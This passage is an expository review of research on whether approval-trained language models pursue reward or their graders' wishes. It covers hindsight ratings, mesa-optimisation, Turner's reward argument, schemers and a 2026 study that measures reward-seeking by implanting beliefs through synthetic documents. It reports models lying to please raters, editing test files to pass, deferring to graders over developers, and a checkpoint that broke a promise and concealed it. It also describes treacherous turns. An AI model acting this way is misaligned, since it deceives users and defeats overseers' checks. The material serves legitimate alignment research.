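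That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations had a single run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to cheat. The result shows that a learned overseer is harder to train with, but it provides little evidence about whether one would be safe once the agent became competent, which is the case that matters for assistants.

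Short-sighted training has drawbacks even when the overseer is perfect. AlphaGo's famous 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol baffled top players, and an overseer who doesn't understand a move will not approve of it. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that training language-model agents over many steps mainly helped them carry out long tasks and recover from errors, and did not consistently improve individual steps. The paper didn't test MONA, but such skills are hard to reward one step at a time unless the overseer recognises them as they happen. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems, which they thought in 2025 were too weak to justify its drawbacks. They add that MONA removes only the training incentive for long schemes, and that a model might pursue one for other reasons.

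### Ratings after the consequences

MONA forbids the overseer to look at results. Another line of work goes the opposite way and makes sure that the rater has seen them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trace much of the harm in RLHF to the rater's having to guess how things will turn out, when the assistant has just influenced the guess. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation and $U(s,z)$ how well she will fare if the world is in state $s$ and she acts on $z$. Her rating at the end of the chat reflects

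$$E_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[\,U(s,z)\,\big]$$

where $b(\cdot\mid z)$ is her own belief about the world. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, replaces that belief with a prediction $P^W$ from a separate model that hasn't seen the conversation:

$$E_{s\sim P^W}\big[\,U(s,z)\,\big]$$

After a failed booking, the first expression gives the lie a high value, because a traveller who believes she has a ticket expects to fly. The second takes into account that she has no ticket, so the lie sends her to the airport for nothing, while an honest report lets her book another flight. The prediction may be wrong, but the assistant's answer can't make it more wrong, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting its answer.

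Liang and colleagues trained small open language models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping case, the adviser could see the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, simulated what happened after the purchase, and gave the ratings. When the ratings were immediate, satisfaction rose throughout training while the customer's real benefit fell below zero. The adviser learned to make false claims, for example that a television had 8K resolution. When the ratings came after the simulated outcome, both satisfaction and real benefit rose.

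They then tested the trained advisers with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the adviser after making their decision, and again after learning whether what they had bought met their requirements.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
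| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

The ratings at the end of the chat hardly differed, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the adviser that served people better. The training feedback was simulated in both cases, and the purchases were not the participants' own, but real people became less satisfied when they learned the truth.

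Hindsight brings the actual rater closer to the informed judge, who rates the lie 0, but it only weakens the incentive to mislead the rater. She still remembers the conversation and takes it into account, so a pleasant manner can still raise her rating. She also learns only what the outcome reveals. In the main version of the method, that was limited information, such as whether the product met a stated requirement, and an adviser could benefit from not mentioning any other fault. Some results take years to appear or never reach the user.

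Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight for a different reason, which is that feedback based on outcomes again gives the model a reason to arrange outcomes over several steps, as it did with hidden code in the loan environment. They would rather keep the overseer's foresight and deal with single deceptive answers separately, by giving overseers better help in judging them. In the shopping experiment, the outcome was a better guide to the shopper's interests than her first impression. But in the loan experiment, profit was a worse guide to what the developer wanted than the rule against using nationality, because the rule expressed a goal that profit did not measure.

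For the booking assistant, the overseer has a middle option between the two positions. He can read the tool's log before rating the report, so he has full knowledge of the booking without waiting to see what the traveller does. This works because the relevant fact already exists when the assistant reports it. Advice about a career or a marriage has no such log, so the developer has to choose between ratings given at the time, when the rater can be misled about the future, and ratings given later, when the assistant may have helped to shape how content the rater is.

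## The case that the training signal does not fix the goal

Some researchers deny that anyone can work out what a trained system pursues from its training target alone. The arguments for world-directed goals and for bounded goals both depend on this inference. The first starts from the fact that a rating depends on a person's state of mind, and the second from the fact that training gives reward one episode at a time. On these researchers' view, an assistant trained on the traveller's ratings might pursue her rating, her contentment or a cheerful turn of phrase, or it might pursue nothing.

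### What a system is optimised for and what it optimises

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish a system's purpose, what somebody optimised it to do, from its goal, what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap has a purpose, since its designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle, but it has no goal because it does no searching itself. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that do well on an objective represented inside it. Good results alone don't show that a system is an optimiser, because that depends on its internal workings.

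Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights for ones that do well on a criterion. The network it finds is sometimes an optimiser too. Hubinger and colleagues call the training criterion the base objective and the network's own criterion the mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, the base objective no longer affects what the network does, so an assistant acts on what it has learned even if its raters later change their minds.

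Their illustration is an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn exactly the same reward. If the agent has learned the second objective and is put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it will navigate as skilfully as before, but to the red objects instead of the doors. Most of the booking assistant's training has the same ambiguity. When a booking succeeds, the accurate report is also the one that pleases the traveller, so she gives the same rating whether the assistant aims to be accurate or to please her.

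Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, which is the objective an ideal observer would infer from a system's behaviour. By this definition, even a bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. An assistant with a fixed habit of confirming bookings could seem throughout training to be trying to please travellers without representing travellers at all. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search leads to coherent objectives, but acknowledge that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

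Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as evidence that the goal a system learns can differ from the objective it was trained on. Natural selection favoured people who spread their genes, yet it produced people who sometimes decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy that would not hold up under close scrutiny. It shows that a mismatch is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often training a language model would produce one.

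### Reward as a force on the weights

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, makes a more specific claim in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Many people had expected a sufficiently capable reinforcement-learning system to value reward itself. Turner thinks this misreads what reward does. In its simplest form, the kind of training he discusses changes the weights $\theta$ after each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by

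$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta+\eta\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and the last factor is the direction that makes $y$ more likely. The reward is a number that scales the change. It isn't part of $x$, so the assistant need never observe it.

Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button when the robot puts trash in a can. The reward strengthens the computations the robot's network was using to process trash and cans. Suppose the robot later discovers that the button causes these updates. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of picking up trash, so a robot that has come to care about trash has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner calls a system a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward, and this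 robot doesn't.

Turner responds to the objection that training selects systems for high reward and so should produce systems that pursue reward. He argues that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that evolution produced people who care above all about spreading their genes. He adds that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching the only red object in the maze.

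In the booking case, suppose the assistant confirmed a failed booking out of a habit of ending on good news. The traveller's high rating strengthens that habit. The rating strengthens reasoning about ratings only if such reasoning helped produce the answer. When asked why a system wouldn't think about reward from the beginning, Turner gave the example of a robot that works in a blue room. Nobody expects the robot to start thinking that putting trash away will make the wall blue, and he saw no more reason to expect a system to think about reward early on.

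He expects generally intelligent systems to have some weaker values about reward, as some people do, but he writes that pursuing it is "not the overdetermined default outcome".

### Where the argument is weakest

In 2023 Turner added a note that limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. These methods raise or lower the probability of actions according to the reward that followed, and do not plan with a model of the environment. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with one of these methods, so the argument still covers standard RLHF.

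The strongest reply, from *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong, concerns exactly these methods. It uses a choice between two levers, one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever. If the rewards are swapped, it keeps pulling left, and even with further training it unlearns the habit slowly. A second network is trained in the same way, but it has a memory and receives the history of its rewards, and the levers are swapped from time to time. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches, even though its weights are frozen. The training method has no representation of the environment, yet it has produced a network that tracks which lever gives the reward.

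The network's behaviour approximates a calculation. Suppose the better lever pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the evidence so far leaves a 1% chance that they have swapped. Each unpaid pull multiplies the odds of a swap by $0.8/0.2=4$. After three unpaid pulls in a row the odds are 64 to 99, still below even. After four they are 256 to 99, so a player who wants as much reward as possible changes levers. (This ignores the small chance of another swap in the meantime.)

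A language model resembles the network with a memory because it reads the whole conversation before each reply, so it could learn to infer from the chat what the user is likely to reward. But the network doesn't meet Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, since pulling the rewarded lever is also the whole task. The network might be following the reward or the numbers it receives as input, and these would differ if somebody fed it a false history.

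Developers sometimes build the reward model into the finished system. In best-of-n sampling, the assistant writes several answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The combined system searches for a high score each time it is used, whatever the assistant's own objective is. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, likewise chooses moves by searching for positions it rates as likely to lead to a win.

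Language models also weaken Turner's point about the blue wall. Their pretraining data includes text about reinforcement learning, graders and reward, so a model may produce some reasoning about what will score well before anyone trains it on ratings. Training can then strengthen that reasoning. In 2022 Turner wrote that he had not analysed this case. He has since accepted that RLHF may well reinforce such thoughts, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to make reward a model's primary goal.

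Broad training may also favour systems that pursue reward. Turner himself noted that if a system both solves mazes and writes sonnets, each task might reinforce reward-focused thinking, while each special skill is reinforced by only one of them. He answered that broad training selects just as strongly for systems that simply do the rewarded activities.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion, who worked on reward learning in the brain, expects smart systems to pursue reward but thinks RLHF models would start with a general idea of what people reward them for doing. That idea would concern people's judgements, and it could be wrong in ways that reward alone would not reveal.

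The replies don't refute Turner's more modest point, which is that the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't imply that a system pursues its reward. Anyone who claims that a particular system does has to show why, and so does anyone who claims that it pursues only the task.

### The same signal from a different source

In early 2021, Rohin Shah and Scott Garrabrant debated Garrabrant's warning about human models in the comments under *2019 review voting results*, the outcome of a LessWrong vote on the best posts of 2019. Shah brought up iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current system answer those, and the combined answers train the next version. In some early experiments, a program broke down the questions instead, on simple problems such as permutations. Shah asked whether systems trained that way had an incentive to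 manipulate the program and, if not, whether anything would change if a human gave literally identical feedback.

Garrabrant thought nothing would change in practice. The trained system has no means of influencing the program, so no update rewards it for trying, and using a person who does exactly what the program does wouldn't change that. He thought some odd counterfactual incentive to manipulate the process remained, but agreed that it wouldn't affect the result. Shah thought such incentives exist in any situation and don't matter as long as training never invokes them.

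Garrabrant made one exception, for a system that is told, or can work out, that it is dealing with a human. Such a system might ignore the training signal and carry out a treacherous turn, in which it behaves well until it can get away with pursuing something else. He set this case aside because he thought that in such a world "we likely already lost".

Turner's update formula supports the main answer. It contains a prompt, an answer and a number, which is the reward. If these and the random draws are the same at every step, the final weights are the same whether the reward came from a contractor, a program or a die. Strictly, this limits the exception too. A system that deduces from its prompts and rewards that a human is present would wrongly deduce the same thing if a program supplied identical prompts and rewards. The two systems can differ only if something besides the source of the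 reward differs, such as a line in the prompt that mentions a human.

Training a system on a person's approval can't settle what objective it learns, because a signal that concerns no person could have produced the same system. The argument that approval-trained goals are about the world from the start therefore can't rest only on the training target being a fact about a person. Developers already swap the signal in the last stage of RLHF, when a reward model scores responses in place of the contractors.

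The swap does not help the other side's case. A program that reproduced the traveller's ratings exactly would also give a false confirmation a score of 0.9. An assistant trained on the program might find that the easiest way to predict its scores was to model a traveller who sees only the chat. It would then learn about human gullibility even though a program rated it. Garrabrant still had a related worry about richer tasks. He wrote that a system that must predict people over a wide range of inputs has an incentive to learn how to manipulate them, even if it has no incentive to actually manipulate them, because prediction and manipulation are such similar skills.

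### Which motives survive training

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed the behavioral selection model to predict which motives an AI system will have after training. The model centres on a causal graph in which a motive influences the system's actions, the actions influence the reward, and the reward determines how much influence the motive has after the next update. A system that does well is also more likely to be deployed to users, which has further consequences in the world. In this model, very different motives can gain influence, as long as they lead to well-rewarded actions.

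They group the motives that would do best into three families:

- Fitness-seekers, which want to do well in the selection itself.
- Schemers, which behave well in training for the sake of a later goal.
- Mixtures of narrower motives, none of which is about reward or selection, that together produce well-rewarded behaviour.

All three kinds of motive could produce the false confirmation. A fitness-seeker writes it to get the rating, and a schemer writes it because well-rated assistants reach more users. A mixture might include a liking for good news and a habit of closing each task neatly. In the earlier invented numbers, all three average 0.98, while the motive the developer presumably wanted, to report what the tool returned, averages 0.82. The signal therefore works against honest reporting but doesn't favor any one of the three motives that produce the lie.

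The formula for the policy that exactly maximises reward minus the drift penalty makes this precise. Suppose again that the starting model writes a false confirmation after 1% of tool errors. In nine out of ten of these cases it reasons beforehand only about ending on good news, and in the tenth about what will get a high rating. Assume that this reasoning counts as part of the answer and reflects the motive. Both kinds of answer earn a reward of 0.9, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. With $\beta=0.1$, false confirmations rise to about 97% of answers after errors, but the ratio between the motives is still nine to one, with about 87 percentage points coming from reasoning about good news and 10 from reasoning about ratings.

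Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, and what a model learns on one task affects others. If reasoning about ratings also helps in coding and essay-writing, those tasks strengthen it further, while the liking for good news grows only on tasks where good news raises ratings. The result then depends on the starting model's inclinations and how well each motive carries over between tasks, neither of which the training target specifies.

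### Five objectives that fit the same ratings

A participant in the 2021 thread quoted a list that pairs easily measured goals with the goals people care about. One pair is improving someone's reported life satisfaction and helping her live a good life. Another is persuading her and helping her find out what is true. An assistant trained on approval might have learned either goal in such a pair, or an unrelated one.

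Five candidates cover most of the possibilities for the booking assistant. The simplest is a feature of the text, here a cheerful confirmation. The others are the reward model's score, the recorded rating, the traveller's satisfaction at the end of the chat, and her real interest. Suppose that a booking has failed and she sees only the chat, and consider four situations:

- She would believe a false confirmation, and grading works as usual.
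- A fault in the software stores every thumbs-down as a thumbs-up and the reverse, and the assistant knows it.
- A reward model that overrates long answers grades the chat in her place.
- The assistant is sure that nobody will grade the chat or train on it.

| What the assistant pursues | The user is misled | The rating is entered wrongly | A model replaces the rater | Nobody is grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
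| A cheerful confirmation in the text | Confirms the booking | Confirms it | Confirms it | Confirms it |
| The reward model's score | Confirms it, if the model learned from ratings like hers | Confirms it, since the fault doesn't touch the score until developers retrain the model | Confirms it at great length | Has nothing to gain, so other motives decide |
| The recorded rating | Confirms it | Reports the error, because her thumbs-down will count in its favour | Confirms it at great length, if the score goes into the record | Has nothing to gain, so other motives decide |
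| Her satisfaction at the end of the chat | Confirms it | Confirms it, despite the bad entry | Confirms it at the length she likes | Confirms it |
| Her real interest | Reports the error | Reports it | Reports it briefly, despite the lower score | Reports it |

When a booking succeeds and grading works as usual, all five assistants tell the traveller it succeeded and get a good rating. This happens in four chats out of five if the booking tool fails 20% of the time, and in 99 out of 100 if it fails 1% of the time. These chats provide no evidence about which objective the assistant has. An observation changes the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under them, and here that ratio is 1, so even a million such chats would not change the odds.

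The failed bookings are informative, but ordinary grading separates only the last row from the rest. Separating the other four requires changing the grading. The broken button shows whether a system pursues the recorded rating or satisfaction. Removing the graders shows whether it pursues satisfaction rather than the rating or the score, provided the assistant believes the graders are gone.

A single test can mislead. With the reversed button, the assistant that cares only about its record reports the error, just as one that serves the traveller would. The cheerful-text and satisfaction rows match in all four columns, so telling those two assistants apart takes another situation, in which the traveller can read the tool's log and would be annoyed by a false confirmation. The assistant that wants her satisfied then reports the error, while the one with a fixed habit of cheerful text confirms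 the booking anyway.

These tests identify behavioural objectives in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, and an assistant with mixed motives may have different ones in different settings. It might serve people's interests in programming, where software tests catch most errors, but seek their satisfaction in conversations about companionship. A schemer that recognised a test could imitate the behaviour in any row of the table, most likely the last.

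The alternative is to look inside the system. In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, a conversation published by Bensinger (2021), Garrabrant doubted that this could distinguish manipulation from honest help. Shah was considerably more optimistic about oversight. With what he called a bunch of caveats, he also leaned towards expecting training to usually produce the objective its developers intended.

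## Evidence on whether trained models follow their graders

As long as bookings succeed and the grading works, five different objectives would earn the booking assistant the same ratings. Telling them apart requires changing the grading, which a developer can't easily do in the middle of a real training run. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, kept the grading the same and changed what a model believed about it. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents that implied opposite grader preferences, gave both copies the same tasks, and measured how much their behaviour differed.

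One definition of reward-seeking is the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its behaviour depend on what it believes the grader rewards. Earning high reward is not enough, so Turner's robot that cares about trash is not a reward-seeker. Graders here include monitors that watch deployed systems. The definition applies to one kind of situation at a time, so a model can be a reward-seeker in programming but not in conversation.

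### Changing beliefs outside the prompt

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and they sometimes mention graders explicitly. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray-looking block of data describing a grader that rewards even numbers. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy of the model's weights saved partway through training) reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and returned 4. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took the action the grader favoured in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, they took the favoured action without writing about graders. Some of those actions may have had other causes, and the written reasoning doesn't show which.

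An easier alternative is to state the grader's preference in the prompt alongside a conflicting preference from someone else, then swap the two. Højmark and colleagues found that this worked on models they had instructed to favour one party. Models without that instruction often ignored the stated preferences and wrote the code unless the prompt urged them to think about the conflict. Some models recognised the conflict as a test. In one transcript, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised this and wrote its code in the style the user wanted.

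The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs with synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of documents set in a world where some claim is true, and the model under study trains on them as it once trained on ordinary text. The researchers used about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens (fragments of words), for each claim. One document was the script of a screencast about the way of building lists that OpenAI's graders favour. Another was the transcript of a company meeting at which OpenAI's leadership insisted on double quotation marks. The documents describe only what somebody rewards or prefers. They are not meant to show an AI model acting on it, because a model trained on such scenes might copy them.

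Most of the claims were about three choices of programming style: whether to build a list in one line or with a loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors and carry on or let the program stop. None of these choices has a correct answer, so a model is unlikely to change its style unless somebody wants it to.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Suppose such documents convince the booking assistant that its grader rewards short confirmations, and its confirmations get shorter. It may be trying to please the grader. But developers usually design graders to reward what users want, so it may instead have inferred that travellers like short confirmations and be trying to please them.

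Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem, which they call belief transfer, with a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. After training it to please OpenAI's leadership, they gave it documents about an invented EU regulation favouring one-line lists. The model adopted one-line lists and explained in its reasoning that the leadership cares deeply about complying with EU law. Its behaviour shifted by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the shift didn't reveal whom the model was trying to please.

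Their remedy is to set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a feature $f$ and that another party prefers the alternative, $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. The gap between them is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the other party, such as the developer's leadership, and $R$ is the share of answers that contain $f$. If the booking assistant writes short confirmations 70% of the time when it believes that graders want them short and travellers want them long, and 30% of the time when it believes the opposite, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. An assistant that serves travellers would have a negative gap. An assistant with a fixed habit of cheerful text would have a gap of zero, because neither party's wishes affect what it writes.

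A difference in percentage points can understate the effect when one of the rates is already close to 0 or 100%, since such a rate has little room to move. For most results Højmark and colleagues therefore use

$$\Delta_f = \mathrm{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On the logit scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.41 and a rise from 89% to 99% as 2.50. The logit of 0 or 1 is infinite, so the rate for a feature that appears in $k$ of $n$ answers is smoothed to $(k+1)/(n+2)$.

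The grader in the documents is an automated OpenAI program that scores code. Its opponent is either the worldwide community of developers who use AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, or EU law. EU law is the control because a model has little reason to consider it while programming.

### Tests on models with known aims

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, because nobody knows in advance whom an ordinary model is trying to please. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python exercises, the method identified the right party each time. For example, the grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 points against users on the choice between one-line lists and loops.

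On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version's gap leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this more to the model than to their method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the training had worked least well on this version. When asked directly, it named users as its priority 82% of the time, while the grader-pleasing version named its grader 99% of the time. Training had still moved the gap towards users on all four sets. The explanation is plausible, but a developer who measured this model without knowing its history could have concluded that it followed its grader, so changes in the gap are safer evidence than its direction.

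A harder test used two models from Redwood Research, which had trained them on programming tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the automatic tests. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. The documents from the Apollo and OpenAI team never mention this trick, and the team had no part in the training. This is how the gaps for one-line lists changed on the short Python exercises:

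| Model | Average gap in the grader's favour, original model | After training that taught it to cheat | Gap against users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points | 29, rising to 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points | 0, rising to 7 |

Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5, and the gaps are consistent with this. The cheating models generally had larger gaps on the other sets of tasks too. The exception was Kimi K2.5 on one set, where the measurement was very uncertain because the model almost never caught errors, whatever the documents described.

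Cheating on tests isn't necessarily reward-seeking, since a model could learn to skip difficult tests by habit and never consider what the grader wants. But a habit of editing test files wouldn't make a model care whether its grader likes double quotation marks, so the larger gaps suggest that the training had strengthened something more general. The original gpt-oss-120b, which had no special training to cheat, also showed some deference to graders, with a 33-point gap.

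### The trend during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run for o3 that included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. They gave the copies 14 sets of coding tasks. Four sets came from the earlier tests, and the other ten placed the code in an awkward situation, such as filing a compliance report that, if honest, would ground an airline's fleet. The researchers scored only the style of the code.

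Averaged over the 14 sets, the model's preference for the grader over each of users, the leadership and EU law grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Højmark and colleagues put the probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first at 1.000 for all three comparisons. For pairs without the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. The probability of an increase was 0.623 for users against the leadership, 0.835 for the leadership against EU law and 0.980 for users against EU law. The model's preference for users over EU law therefore very probably grew too, but by much less than its preference for the grader.

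Results varied between the individual sets. On short Python exercises, the gap between grader and users clearly grew against every opponent. On a set of longer programming exercises, the probabilities of growth were only 0.598 to 0.806. On one set that mixed code with moral dilemmas, the probability was 0.171, so the gap probably shrank. Among the ten awkward situations, 20 of the 30 comparisons had a probability of growth above 0.95.

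These probabilities account for chance in which answers the researchers sampled but not for chance in the training of each copy, because every reported rate comes from a single copy. In a separate check, the researchers trained five copies of a smaller model for the same condition, and the copies' rates fell within 4 to 6 points of one another. The true variation is probably larger, because the check used an earlier version of the method and any two of its copies shared more than 80% of their documents.

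### When the grader rewards honesty

Because the choice of quotation marks has no bearing on safety, Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. In one condition, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing at any cost and a leadership that demands honesty. The other condition swapped these preferences. The model then had to complete a programming task using a tool that required a supervisor's permission. The supervisor would give permission only if the model promised never to use the tool, so the model had to break its promise to finish the task.

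| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

Before this extra training, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing barely changed its behaviour. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty cut the rate to 9%. Both copies of the late checkpoint had read that somebody at OpenAI wanted honesty, but this lowered the rate substantially only when the documents attributed that wish to the grader. This comparison is the study's strongest evidence that the late checkpoint gave more weight to its grader than to its developer.

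On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its starting point. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty and promises made the model more honest in general, whatever the documents said about the grader. Because of this side effect, comparing the two copies is more informative than looking at either copy's rate alone.

In one transcript from the late checkpoint, the model's reasoning cited a leadership rule that lying counts as a failure even when the task gets done. It then considered whether the grader would pass an honest report of failure, and concluded that it wouldn't because the grader runs tests, which would fail. So the model promised not to use the tool, used it, and didn't tell the user. The researchers picked this transcript by hand as an illustration, but they report that the late checkpoint's reasoning often makes the choice between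 the rule and the grader explicit.

In a second test, the model was threatened with negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and much larger at the late one.

### Other readings of the growing gap

Later checkpoints might remember the documents better when they matter. When asked directly, every checkpoint recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly, but later checkpoints mentioned the documents' contents more often during the tasks. Among the longest stretches of reasoning on the ten awkward situations, about 1% mentioned them at the early checkpoint and 11% at the late one. Højmark and colleagues reran the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each opponent. But the filter left at most 1.1% of the early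 checkpoint's answers on each of those ten sets, so the early figure rests on very little data.

The models' reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's, although the documents gave each party equal space. This better recall is partly a confound, but a model that thinks about its grader unprompted, while writing a function that filters a list of names, already meets part of the definition of reward-seeking. The gap may therefore reflect both how often a model thinks of its grader and how much it defers when it does, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

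Another possibility is that "grader" is closer in meaning to programming than "leadership" is, so a model that has become better at programming thinks of graders more readily. The researchers propose setting the grader against the official Python style guide, which is even more closely tied to code, but they had not run that experiment. They argue that the growth on tasks with ethical conflicts makes a pure programming effect less likely.

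The models may also have treated the grader as speaking for OpenAI. While training the user-pleasing model, the researchers found that gpt-oss-120b tended to reason that OpenAI's policies rank above users' requests, and that it often gave an OpenAI grader high priority for the same reason. A model that follows the grader for this reason is mistaken about who speaks for its developer, which is a different fault from wanting reward. The comparison with OpenAI's leadership weakens this reading, since the leadership should rank higher still, but a model might reasonably doubt that executives have preferences about details as minor as quotation marks. Later checkpoints rated the documents about every party as only slightly less realistic than earlier checkpoints did. Højmark and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because the ratings may not match what a model absorbs in training.

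With the method that puts preferences in the prompt, the gap did not grow from the early to the late checkpoint, and on many comparisons it shrank. The researchers had expected reward-seeking to grow. They treated this flat result as a failure of the prompt-based method, and the other method's rising result as confirmation that it worked. They also say they had to revise the documents and the training recipe extensively before the results became reliable. A sceptic could suspect that they kept revising until the method produced the result they expected.

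There are still good reasons to prefer the document method. The prompt-based gap changed depending on which part of the prompt held the conflict. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, and its reasoning dwelt more on whether it was being tested. Redwood's two models, meanwhile, provided a test that the researchers had not built themselves. The remaining evidence is a trend from one training run of one family of models. If the document method finds no gap in a new model, developers won't know whether the model is free of reward-seeking or did not absorb the documents.

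### From code graders to approval

The graders in this study were programs that check code, and the people were users whose wishes the model could override. An assistant trained on approval has a reward model that predicts what people will like, so its grader usually favors what its users want, and conflicts between the two are rarer. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested. They suggest that in ordinary chat a model might rely on rough ideas of what satisfies users, and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training.

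The o3 checkpoints also had no safety training, and OpenAI never released them as products. Later training might weaken the tendency, or it might only teach a model which answers graders want on safety questions. The study tests neither possibility.

A large gap doesn't show why a model follows its grader. A model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some later goal would both switch styles when their beliefs about the grader change. Carlsmith calls these terminal and instrumental training-gaming, and the difference matters most once nobody is grading. Redwood's proposed test, in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward, would examine this difference more directly.

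*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, comes closer to approval because it concerned reward models. The researchers used synthetic documents to give a model beliefs about what reward models prefer. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model then generalised to behave accordingly. Similarly, a booking assistant that had read that reward models overrate long confirmations might start writing long ones before any rating had rewarded it for doing so. The experiment is evidence that a model can acquire this tendency, but the researchers set out to produce it, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training does. Ordinary pretraining text also contains articles about reward models and their flaws, so a model could learn the behaviour from reading without a researcher inventing the documents.

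### What developers report about grader awareness

Developers have begun to check their own models for grader awareness, meaning signs in a model's reasoning or internal activity that it expects its work to be graded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor that reads the model's internal activity. The monitor found such signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Versions from early in training also speculated in writing about what a hypothetical grader would check and adapted their answers accordingly.

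Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports that grader awareness increased during training and was lower in settings that resemble real use. It was most common in programming environments where a model could easily exploit the grader. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the card on its company blog, reports grader awareness in about 24% of training episodes in those environments and active exploitation of the grader in 6%.

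Most of this awareness seemed to be a passive expectation of grading, though in some cases the model appeared to act in order to satisfy the grader. When the company's researchers suppressed the internal pattern that corresponds to this awareness, the model's reward in training fell, and some behaviours that graders encourage, mainly habits of style and presentation, became rarer. The researchers saw no serious increase in misbehaviour. A second technique, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, didn't detect grader awareness. The researchers suspect that the concept is too complex for this technique, but without its support, the finding depends on fewer methods.

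Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) caution in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their study, that Anthropic's results concern awareness and don't measure reward-seeking directly. A student can know that a teacher will mark her essay and still write what she thinks is true. The suppression experiment goes somewhat further by showing that the internal pattern affects behaviour. But it didn't test cases where the grader's wishes conflicted with anyone else's, so users may also have liked the habits that disappeared.

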